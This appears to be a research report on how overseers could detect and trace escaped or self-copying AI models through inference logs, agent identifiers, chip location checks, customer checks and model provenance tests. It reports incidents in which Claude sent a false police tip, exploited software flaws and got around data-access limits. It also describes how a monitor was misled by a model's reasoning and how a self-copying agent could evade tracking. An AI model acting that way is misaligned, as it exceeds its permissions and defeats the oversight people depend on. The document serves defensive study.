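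Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery to September 28, which was 72 days after the event. Anthropic told the police nine days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip until then and found it in their records marked as spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter probably prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant that nobody at the receiving end had a reason to complain.

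All three delays were longer than 30 days. If Anthropic had deleted its internal transcripts on the schedule common for business customers, it might never have learned of these events.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, groups it with other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or got around limits on data access. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said those it had found had minimal real-world impact. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

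Earlier, Anthropic had added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment while the test is running. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Faster review is better, but delayed review can still help. The runs behind the four break-in incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a check running a few hours behind could have cut many of them short.

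Checking every log requires automation. A person spending one minute per transcript would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million flagged in the large search, so Anthropic had Claude read them. But an AI reviewer's errors can depend on the model it is reviewing. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. A system trying to avoid detection could write such reasoning on purpose.

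People can also dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This mistake becomes more likely as a monitor gives more false alarms.

### Copied agents on a provider's model

Logs are most useful against an agent that has copied its files but still rents its model, because the provider can cut it off without knowing where the files are. Suppose an OpenClaw agent sets up 50 copies of itself on servers around the world, all using a closed-weight model from the same provider. Models usually have no memory of earlier requests, so each copy's software has to keep sending the agent's instructions and relevant memories. The same distinctive passages therefore appear in requests from every copy, even if each has its own account. Once investigators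 have identified one copy, the provider can search its logs for those passages and cut off all the matching accounts. The agent's files would remain on the 50 servers but would be inactive.

Tracing copies through inference logs depends on somebody identifying the first copy. An agent that quietly earns money or sends messages looks much like any other program that calls a model. Copies may rewrite their own instructions until they no longer match, and thousands of harmless agents share the same default text. Under some customers' terms, the provider keeps no text to search. If the copies buy access through a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's account.

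The provider loses control if the agent switches to another model, although switching from a frontier model to an open-weight one would currently make the agent somewhat weaker. The agent might still depend on a provider, because many companies rent out access to open-weight models and can keep their own logs. Those companies would then have to share information to stop the agent, since it could go to another company if one refused it. To avoid every provider that could refuse its requests, the agent would have to run the weights itself, on rented or hijacked GPUs.

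### Agent identifiers

An agent's actions are visible mainly to the websites and services it uses, which have no access to the provider's log. Agent identifiers would link those actions to the log. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system. An instance could be as specific as a single chat session. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information such as the system's safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down if it malfunctions.

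With such a scheme, a bank that received a strange series of payment requests could report the identifier, and the provider could find the matching log entries within minutes. They would no longer have to guess the source from the style of the text or the network address.

If an agent's identifier is just text in its files, every copy of the agent will present the same one. The issuer could instead tie each identifier to a secret key that stays inside a particular machine's hardware, so that a copy on another machine would have to apply for its own identifier. Even if an identifier is easy to copy, its use from two distant places at the same time suggests that a copy of the agent exists.

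The bigger problem is that an agent can leave its identifier out. Identifiers help against agents that evade oversight only if services refuse unidentified agents, which requires telling agents apart from people. Some services also have good reasons to accept anonymous visitors. Witnesses may be afraid to give their names to a police tip line, for example. The Philadelphia tip went to a spam folder, so an identifier would have let the police trace it to Anthropic only if someone had opened that folder.

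### The four cases

Logs are most useful in case A, where a frontier model starts an extra instance inside its developer's data center. If the instance uses the normal serving system, its requests are in the log, but investigators have to notice them among millions of others. If it bypasses that system, reconciliation can reveal the missing computing time, unless the instance uses very little or controls the measurements. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents internally with weaker protections. Such controls would leave investigators fewer innocent exceptions to rule out.

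In case B, the copied model runs on outside hardware, so its activity does not appear in the developer's log. Even so, if an attack appears to come from the developer's model and a complete log contains no matching activity, either an outside copy exists or someone has misidentified the model. The cloud company that rents out the servers can see that the GPUs are in use, but it has no list of requests to compare with that use.

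For an open-weight model on rented GPUs (case C), the only inference log is the one the customer chooses to keep. The owner of a hijacked machine can do a simple form of reconciliation, because GPUs that should be idle overnight have an expected computing time of zero. A university that checked overnight GPU use every morning could find an intruder's instance without knowing anything about the model.

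The owner of a gaming computer (case D) could do the same but has little reason to. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so a model running on it continuously would use up to about 11 kilowatt-hours a day. The owner might notice the noise or the electricity bill, but an instance that ran only while someone was playing games would be much harder to spot.

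## Compute tracking: knowing where the chips are and who uses them

Every instance of a model runs on physical chips, even if no one logs its requests. Copying a weight file costs almost nothing, but each additional instance of a large model needs its own data-center GPUs. These are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few designers. If overseers knew where all such chips were, they would know every place where a large model could run at a useful speed, even if they had lost track of its weights.

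This would give them an upper limit rather than an inventory. To narrow it down, they would also have to know which data center houses each chip, who is renting it and what it is computing. Most of the tools for this come from US export controls, which since 2022 have been designed to keep the most advanced chips out of China. The tools are mainly meant to find chips that have moved to the wrong place. An AI system that copies itself would use chips that have not moved, so a tool that works well against smugglers may do little against it.

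### Measuring how far away a chip is

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to Jacob Feldgoise, who studies export controls at Georgetown University (cited in Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Nobody tracks it along the way. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), it was impossible at the time to know where a chip was or who owned it after export.

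The leading proposal for changing this is delay-based location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sets out the method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its built-in secret key and returns. A valid signature identifies the chip, and the random number ensures that the reply wasn't recorded earlier. The server also measures how long the reply took.

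That time limits the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away, since the signal has to go there and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fiber. If a reply returns in 10 ms, the chip is within about 1,500 km, or within about 1,000 km if the signal travels through fiber.

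| Reply time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fiber | Where a chip could be if the server is in Singapore (speed of light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Singapore and nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Much of Southeast Asia, but not mainland China |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Also Hong Kong and Shenzhen |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Also Shanghai |

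The fiber figure is tighter but less safe, because radio links are faster than fiber, so a verifier who wants a guarantee has to use the speed of light. An honest chip usually seems farther away than it is, since cables take detours and signing takes time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts that the check will usually be precise only to the level of a country, though a server very close to the chip can do much better. That extra precision is sometimes necessary. For example, Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back in under a millisecond. Using several servers can also narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

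The check works only if nobody can extract the chip's key, since anyone who had it could answer from a different place. The landmark servers also have to report their measurements accurately. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an attacker who took over a server could falsify its measurements directly.

When all this holds, a fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because congestion or a deliberate delay could also cause it. The absence of a reply is even harder to interpret, because the chip could be in China, in a warehouse or discarded. In a fleet of 1,056 data-center GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, 450 of every 100,000 chips would stop replying each year because of faults alone, so someone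 has to keep a register of replacements.

Location checks can also conflict with weight security. The most secure research networks that RAND and the SL5 task force describe have no outside connection, so their chips could not respond to a landmark server outside the network. The operator would have to allow one inside and trust whoever runs it.

These problems are manageable for export control, because knowing roughly where most chips are is useful. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They say engineers have built a basic prototype for NVIDIA's H100. Feldgoise and two colleagues simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks.

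### Laws and vendors' tools in late 2026

The United States does not yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported advanced chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). By mid-November, Congress was considering including it and two other chip-security bills in the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

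Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that delay-based checks are only one of about four options under the committee's version, which "periodic" on-site inspections would also satisfy. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, so a bill enacted in December 2026 might change nothing until December 2027. Rehman also objects that the text doesn't require inspections to be random, which would give owners time to move chips.

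In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that their company, a member of the association, could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Although they put nothing in writing, Foster's account is believable because NVIDIA already has a product that does something similar.

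That product, Fleet Intelligence, is free software for monitoring data-center GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence monitored more than 100,000 GPUs at that point (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive said in written Senate testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

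Opponents of the bill also argue that location features would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that flaws in these features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Such flaws matter more if the adversary is an AI system that can find them, because one flaw shared by every chip could give it access to many machines. The risk depends on the design. A component that only signs random numbers gives an attacker little to exploit, while management software with broad access to a server gives it much more.

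The bill would not help overseers stop a chip they had located. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, states that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. This partly answers the security objection, but an overseer who finds a suspicious chip would still need help from its owner or the local police.

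### Smuggled chips

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. NVIDIA says at least 100,000 GPUs are under Fleet Intelligence, less than a quarter of that estimate. At eight per server, the chips that reached China would fill about 56,000 servers, and each server could run Kimi K2.6 if all the chips had at least 80 GB of memory.

The estimate is very uncertain. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate how much smuggling remains hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is hidden.

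Large-scale chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely smuggling routes through universities and Southeast Asian countries. It also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Jensen Huang told senators he believed computers with NVIDIA's chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

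The owners of smuggled chips paid a lot for them and presumably keep them busy, so an escaped model would have to rent them or break in, as it would anywhere else. But an owner who found an intruder on smuggled hardware would have good reason not to tell American authorities or NVIDIA. An upper limit on where models can run would leave these chips out if it counted only known hardware, and overseers would get little cooperation from their owners.

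Delay-based checks cannot locate a chip in transit, because the chip has to be switched on and connected. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, says US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they considered likely to be diverted. This method is more practical for a few suspicious shipments than for millions of chips.

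### Counting chips in a data center

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site with 20,000 of these GPUs draws about 25 megawatts, as much as 20,000 American homes. A single server, however, could run in an office building without anyone outside noticing.

Inspectors who know which chips a site should hold can visit and compare serial numbers, but labels are easy to fake. American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the alleged scheme used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors after the real servers had left. They recommend checking that equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message, which a dummy cannot do.

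Another of their proposals requires no visit. A regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a place such as a US embassy. If 5% of a large stock has disappeared, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. This works because the owner does not know which chips the regulator will ask for, and the regulator needs to sample fewer chips when a larger share is missing.

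None of these methods would detect a self-copying system. If an open-weight model takes over a server in a university data center, the serial numbers still match, the chips sign correctly and the location is right. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point about export controls. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same. The article is right that location means little without knowing the user, but overseers can still use a list of chips to find out whom to ask.

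### Checking who the customer is

The owner of a data center usually knows who pays for each machine. "Know your customer" checks, which banks have long used, are meant to confirm that the payer is who they claim to be. A simple check requires company documents. A stricter one also covers who owns the company and whether its business explains what it is buying.

Since November 19, 2026, US export rules have pushed data centers abroad to check more strictly who uses their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The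 same rule abolished an export category for AI model weights, which the government had created in 2025 but never enforced. The controls now apply to the hardware and its users and no longer name the weights.

"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

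| What someone wants to run | H100s needed | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, two bytes per parameter | 1 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, four bits | 8 | 1% |
| Trillion-parameter model, two bytes per parameter | 32 | 4% |
| A large training run | 20,000 | 2,600% |

The threshold makes sense for keeping Chinese companies from training frontier models abroad. But someone who wanted to run a few copies of an existing model would stay far below it, even if the rule applied to them. An identity check meant to find rogue copies would have to cover customers renting a single server, or even a single GPU, which would affect thousands of small companies, students and researchers.

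Identity checks would still be an obstacle for a system that acts alone, as they were for the models tested on RepliBench in 2025. But they are less effective if the system can keep trying. A check that stops 98% of false applications lets through one in 50 on average, and software can fill in 50 forms in an afternoon. Cloud companies could counter this by sharing details of rejected applications, but that raises privacy and competition problems.

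### Recognizing a workload from outside

A cloud company can learn something about a customer's work without reading any of it. It can see how many GPUs the customer rents and for how long, how much power the GPUs draw, and how much data they exchange. Guessing the type of work from such signs is called workload classification.

A large training run is relatively easy to track. Thousands of GPUs work on the same model for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so they have to be close together on fast connections. Customers reserve this much hardware well in advance. A cloud company might have only five such customers and could ask each one what it is doing.

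Inference on a modest number of chips is harder to single out, because instances can work independently. A system could run on 2,500 separate eight-GPU servers, or 20,000 GPUs in total, with no fast connection between them. If 50 cloud companies each hosted 50 of these servers, each would see a medium-sized customer with about half the computing power of the export threshold. Only someone who combined the records of all 50 would see a system as large as a major training cluster.

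Because rogue instances are rare among legitimate ones, even an accurate classifier can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company hosts 10,000 servers that run language models, five of which belong to a self-copying system. A classifier that catches all five and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would produce about 105 alarms, of which 100 would be false. The company could investigate 105 alarms once, but perhaps not every day.

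Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that rogue inference looks different from legitimate inference. A copy of Kimi K2.6 that writes fraudulent emails does the same kind of arithmetic as one that answers customers' questions. It might run day and night, but many legitimate jobs do too. A classifier might detect that a server is running a large language model, but power and traffic data alone don't show whether anyone gave permission. If the customer used confidential computing, the cloud company would have only these outside signs.

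Better records might help more than better classifiers. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate the likely effectiveness of this as medium, and that of comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business as low. These ratings are expert judgments about export enforcement, not measured error rates. Finding a rogue copy would be harder than enforcing export rules, because the customer may have a plausible business.

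### A system that copies itself

The simplest way around an identity check is to use an account that has already passed it. If an AI system takes over a company's cloud account, the cloud provider's records still show a real customer and address. The company may notice the charges, and spending limits can keep the damage small, but the identity check does not help until somebody reports the problem.

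A system can also use machines that someone has rented legitimately. A person might start a self-copying agent on purpose, or set up an ordinary business agent that later makes unplanned copies. In both cases, the name on the account is correct, so checking the customer's identity doesn't prevent the copying. But it does give investigators a person to question, which is often the hardest thing to find after an attack. Customer checks are therefore probably more useful for attribution than for prevention.

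Investigators also have to keep up with chains of copies that can cross several countries within hours, as one did in Palisade Research's experiment. A cloud company could act in minutes on a request from another company in the chain if the two had already agreed on whom to contact and what evidence to accept.

Inference split across many weak devices is the hardest arrangement to track. The Chip Security Act applies to advanced AI chips, and Fleet Intelligence monitors data-center GPUs, so neither would cover a network of hijacked TV boxes like the one in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. Extending location checks to billions of phones, televisions and home computers would amount to mass surveillance of their owners, and would still not reveal what the devices were computing.

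### How scarce hardware limits untracked copies

Defenders of compute tracking can fairly reply that the devices that are hardest to track are also nearly useless for running a large model. Zhou and Freeman measured 0.39 tokens a second on 15 TV boxes, or about 34,000 tokens a day. An ordinary agent on a data-center GPU, at 50 tokens a second, produces that many in about 11 minutes.

Even two million such devices would match only about 40 H100s, by the same researchers' estimate. Renting that many H100s would cost $1,920 a day at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. A system with a modest income or one company's stolen cloud account could get more computing power with far less trouble than by hijacking two million televisions.

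Scarcity therefore pushes any system that needs a lot of computing power toward data centers, whose owners expect payment and notice when a GPU is busy. The owner cannot rent out a GPU that a rogue copy is using. Even if overseers never find all the copies, they can limit how much the copies accomplish by keeping them off most of the good hardware. As long as they succeed, the overseers will have far more computing power than the system they are trying to stop.

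The argument is sound for activities that need a lot of computing, such as training a better successor or running a million agents, but weaker for harm that needs little. A server that generates 5,000 tokens a second, the speed assumed in the earlier logging example, can support 100 agents at once, and 100 agents working day and night could run many scams or break-in attempts. An overseer who had excluded the system from 99.9% of suitable servers might still have missed that server.

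The limit also loosens as small models overtake larger ones, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's tests. A list of servers that can hold today's dangerous models will miss many machines that can hold their smaller successors. Overseers could lower the threshold for tracking each year, but it would soon include gaming computers, which nobody registers.

Nor does scarce hardware reduce the number of stored copies, which can wait on a disk until GPUs become cheaper or less closely watched.

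### Cases A to D

If a frontier model starts an extra instance in its developer's data center (case A), the instance runs on chips the developer has already listed, so location checks add nothing. But the developer needs a complete list to reconcile its logs with the computing time used.

Compute tracking could help most in case B, where a frontier model has reached a cloud company abroad. The copy is too large to hide in a TV box or run well on a home computer. If the developer knows when the weights left, cloud companies can look for customers who rented enough GPUs after that date and received a file of about the right size from somewhere other than a public model host. This could reduce thousands of customers to a short list, but only at companies that keep such records and agree to search them. The search would not cover smuggled servers.

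In case C, an open-weight model runs on rented or hijacked GPUs. The same search would not produce a short list, because so many legitimate customers run the same file. Customer checks can still identify whoever rented a machine, but they do not cover hijacked machines.

When a small model runs on a gaming computer (case D), trackers have no list of chips to start from and no cloud customer to check. The hardware limits each copy to the abilities of a 27-billion-parameter model at the speed of one graphics card, but that limit comes from the size of the card's memory and would be the same without chip tracking.

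## Model provenance: telling which model a copy came from

Lists of chips and customers may lead investigators to a server where a language model is running without permission, but they don't show which model it is. If the server holds a leaked copy of a closed-weight frontier model, the developer has had a serious breach and should look for more copies. If it holds an open-weight model, nothing has leaked, and the investigators can concentrate on who started it. Provenance testing is meant to identify which model a weight file or running system is, or which model it descends from.

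A provenance test needs a file to examine, a system to question or some text to read. It can show which model a discovered copy came from, but it cannot find a copy on a server that nobody suspects. It also cannot tell identical copies apart, because they all give the same result.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest test compares cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file's contents. An exact copy of a model always has the same hash as the original. The widely used SHA-256 formula gives a 256-bit number, so an unrelated file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching. The tester needs only the suspect file and the original's hash, so a developer can help others recognize its weights without sharing them.

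Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization and even saving the model in another file format all break the match. A search by hash therefore finds every unaltered copy on the disks it covers but misses any that have been altered.

A developer can also sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025. A company that downloads a model can rely on a valid signature to confirm that the file is genuine. But people can run unsigned files, so signatures do little to stop someone who wants to hide where a model came from.

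### Comparing two sets of weights

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's structure in place, so a descendant's weights resemble its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this resemblance. The null hypothesis is that the two models being compared were trained from separate sets of random starting weights.

The test relies on a symmetry in those random starting points. From one finished model, the researchers can calculate alternative versions that the same training was equally likely to produce. If a suspect model is unrelated to the real version, the real version should be no more similar to the suspect than the alternatives are. If the real version is more similar than all of 99 alternatives, the p-value (the probability of evidence at least this strong when the models are unrelated) is 1 in 100. A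 faster form of the test can give p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test detected all 69 related pairs. The threshold the tester chooses is the false-positive rate, so a threshold of one in a million would wrongly link one unrelated pair in a million. One detected descendant, Llemma, was fine-tuned from a model that was itself fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. The extra training came to 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly found no relation between them.

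The test was also applied to a real leak. In 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-70B on Hugging Face, and it turned out to be an internal model of the French company Mistral. Anyone could already download the file by the time the test confirmed that Mistral had derived the model from Llama 2.

The exact version of the test assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. Simple changes that leave a model's answers the same can hide the relation. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version, which gives up the mathematical guarantee. Its results still behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs, and it recognized every related pair, even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also trace the layers of a smaller Llama model back to the larger one from which Meta had cut them. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot list every possible disguise.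 *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a more recent work on comparing weights, reports that earlier methods fail in many comparisons between closely related models.

All these tests require the weights of both models. Investigators who have seized a server can usually get the suspect model's weights, unless confidential computing prevents them from being read outside the chip. But investigators often have only an address where they can send the model questions.

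### Questioning a running model

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test for that situation. A fine-tuned model often continues a text in the same way as its parent, so the tester sends *T* short, unpredictable prompts to the suspect model and the possible parent, and records only the next token from each. The share of prompts on which the two agree is *μ*.

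Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester needs a baseline. The tester gives the same prompts to several control models that have similar abilities to the possible parent but are not ancestors of the suspect. The suspect agrees with the possible parent on a share *μ* of the prompts and with control model *i* on a share *μᵢ*. For each control, the null hypothesis is that *μ* is no greater than *μᵢ*. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only after rejecting this hypothesis for every control.

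In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the possible parent 46% of the time and with three controls 40%, 36% and 30%. The possible parent's rate is 0.06 higher than the closest control's. To judge whether chance could explain this difference, the tester divides it by the expected random variation, √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*), where *p* is the average of the two rates (0.43) and *T* is the number of prompts. The result is 0.06 / 0.022, or about 2.7, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.3%. The p-values for the other two controls are far smaller.

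Making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one will be misleading. The Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for this by sorting the p-values and holding the smallest to the strictest limit. With an overall limit of 5%, the smallest must be below 5%/3 (1.7%), the middle one below 5%/2 (2.5%) and the largest below 5%. All three pass, so the tester concludes that the suspect is a descendant. If the same percentages had come from only 200 prompts, the largest p-value would have been 11%, and the tester could not have concluded anything.

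The number of prompts needed depends mostly on how much more often the parent agrees with the suspect than the closest control does. The table assumes that this control agrees with the suspect 40% of the time and that the other controls agree far less often.

| Agreement with the true parent | Prompts for a 90% chance of detection, 5% limit | The same, with a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
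| 60% | 110 | 460 |
| 50% | 420 | 1,800 |
| 45% | 1,700 | 7,100 |
| 42% | 10,000 | 44,000 |

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80% to 90% of the descendants, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. It did as well with 500 prompts chosen because known models tend to answer them differently.

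On the more varied of the two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95% to 92%. A larger sample detects smaller similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than descent. The 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so it does not prevent false positives from unrelated models that really are similar.

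CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that its answers differed more from Llama 2's than the answers of two independently trained models did. The controls also have to be well chosen. With four randomly chosen controls on the varied collection, fewer than 10% of positive results were correct.

As with workload classification, false alarms could outnumber correct matches in a search where few of the suspect models are descendants. A positive result from this kind of test is a good reason to get a warrant for the weights, but not enough to accuse anyone.

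Several newer methods also work from behavior. *Stemma* (2026) needs only query access. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal patterns behind a model's refusals and reports high accuracy on 76 derivatives, though its basic form requires the weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely ancestors instead of one, with a chosen level of confidence that the set contains all the true ones. This suits models with more than one parent.

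### Traces of the training order

A developer knows the order in which its model was trained on the data, which outsiders usually don't. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models memorize passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, so an unrelated model has no reason to favor the passages that came late in that order.

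The tester measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage and checks whether it correlates with the passage's position in training. The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but testing more passages makes it easier to distinguish from chance. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages is only as large as the expected random variation. Over a million passages, the same correlation is ten times the expected random variation, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

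Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three with the weakest evidence had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so fine-tuning had obscured their origin only by damaging them. The test also indicated that a model researchers often use to study training probably learned from a different version of its dataset than its documentation states.

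The same group studied what a developer can infer from text alone, without being able to query the model that wrote it. Searching the text for overlaps with the training data required several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method required only a few hundred, but the developer had to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, for comparison. Most of these experiments used toy models, and the more sensitive method stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of those in its original training. That method is still the most relevant one for a hidden copy that sends emails but doesn't answer questions.

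Outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

Developers can also prepare for a leak by training a model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. If an unrelated model would give each planted answer one time in 100, the chance that it gives at least three out of five is about 1 in 100,000. The tester needs only the questions, the expected answers and a way to query the suspected copy.

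Ordinary fine-tuning can erase such fingerprints. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested two older schemes and a new one on three models after fine-tuning them on French conversations. One older fingerprint failed on all three models. The other failed on two and worked 40% of the time on the largest. The new scheme, which plants a statistical pattern in answers on a particular subject, worked every time. It also survived paraphrasing.

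Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes, which identify a model by its answers. Most of the schemes use planted answers. The tests assumed an adversary who holds the weights and knows how the scheme works but not its secrets. For eight schemes, every fingerprint check failed, while the models remained useful to ordinary users. For the other two, 94% and 65% of checks failed.

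These last two figures are less bad than they look, because a developer can ask more than one secret question. If 6% of checks still succeed and do so independently, asking 50 questions gives a 95% chance of at least one success, and one very improbable answer can be strong evidence. But the developer would have to plant many questions in advance, and adversaries will also improve.

A watermark is a pattern in the text itself. In a simple design, the software that picks each token slightly favors tokens on a secret list, which changes at every step and covers half the vocabulary. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 tokens from the lists. The chance that it contains 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000, so a text with that many almost certainly has the watermark.

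A watermark added by the software that runs a model helps identify text from an official service, but anyone who holds the weights can run them with software that adds no watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues leave such watermarks out of their comparison for this reason. Developers can instead train the watermark into the weights, though fine-tuning often destroys it. If a developer watermarks everything its service produces, and other tests trace unmarked text to its model, the missing watermark suggests that an outside copy produced the text.

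| Method | What the tester needs | After ordinary fine-tuning | Against deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The suspect file and the original's hash | No match | No match |
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs | Simple changes defeat it |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust test | Both sets of weights | Found all related pairs | Withstood retraining of single layers |
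| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to 500 to 3,000 prompts, and control models | Found 80% to 90% | Not tested |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Training order and many queries | Strong evidence for 35 of 41 | Not tested |
| Secret questions | A few answers | 0% to 100%, depending on the scheme | 65% to 100% of checks failed |
| Watermark added by the serving software | A few hundred tokens of text | Unaffected if the software stays the same | Absent if the software is replaced |

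### Compressed, merged and distilled models

Compression is rarely the main obstacle to identifying a copy, except when the method relies on hashes. Rounding the weights to four bits preserves their broad pattern, and Zhu and colleagues could recognize models even after a developer had removed whole layers. The watermark-based fingerprint also survived both kinds of compression.

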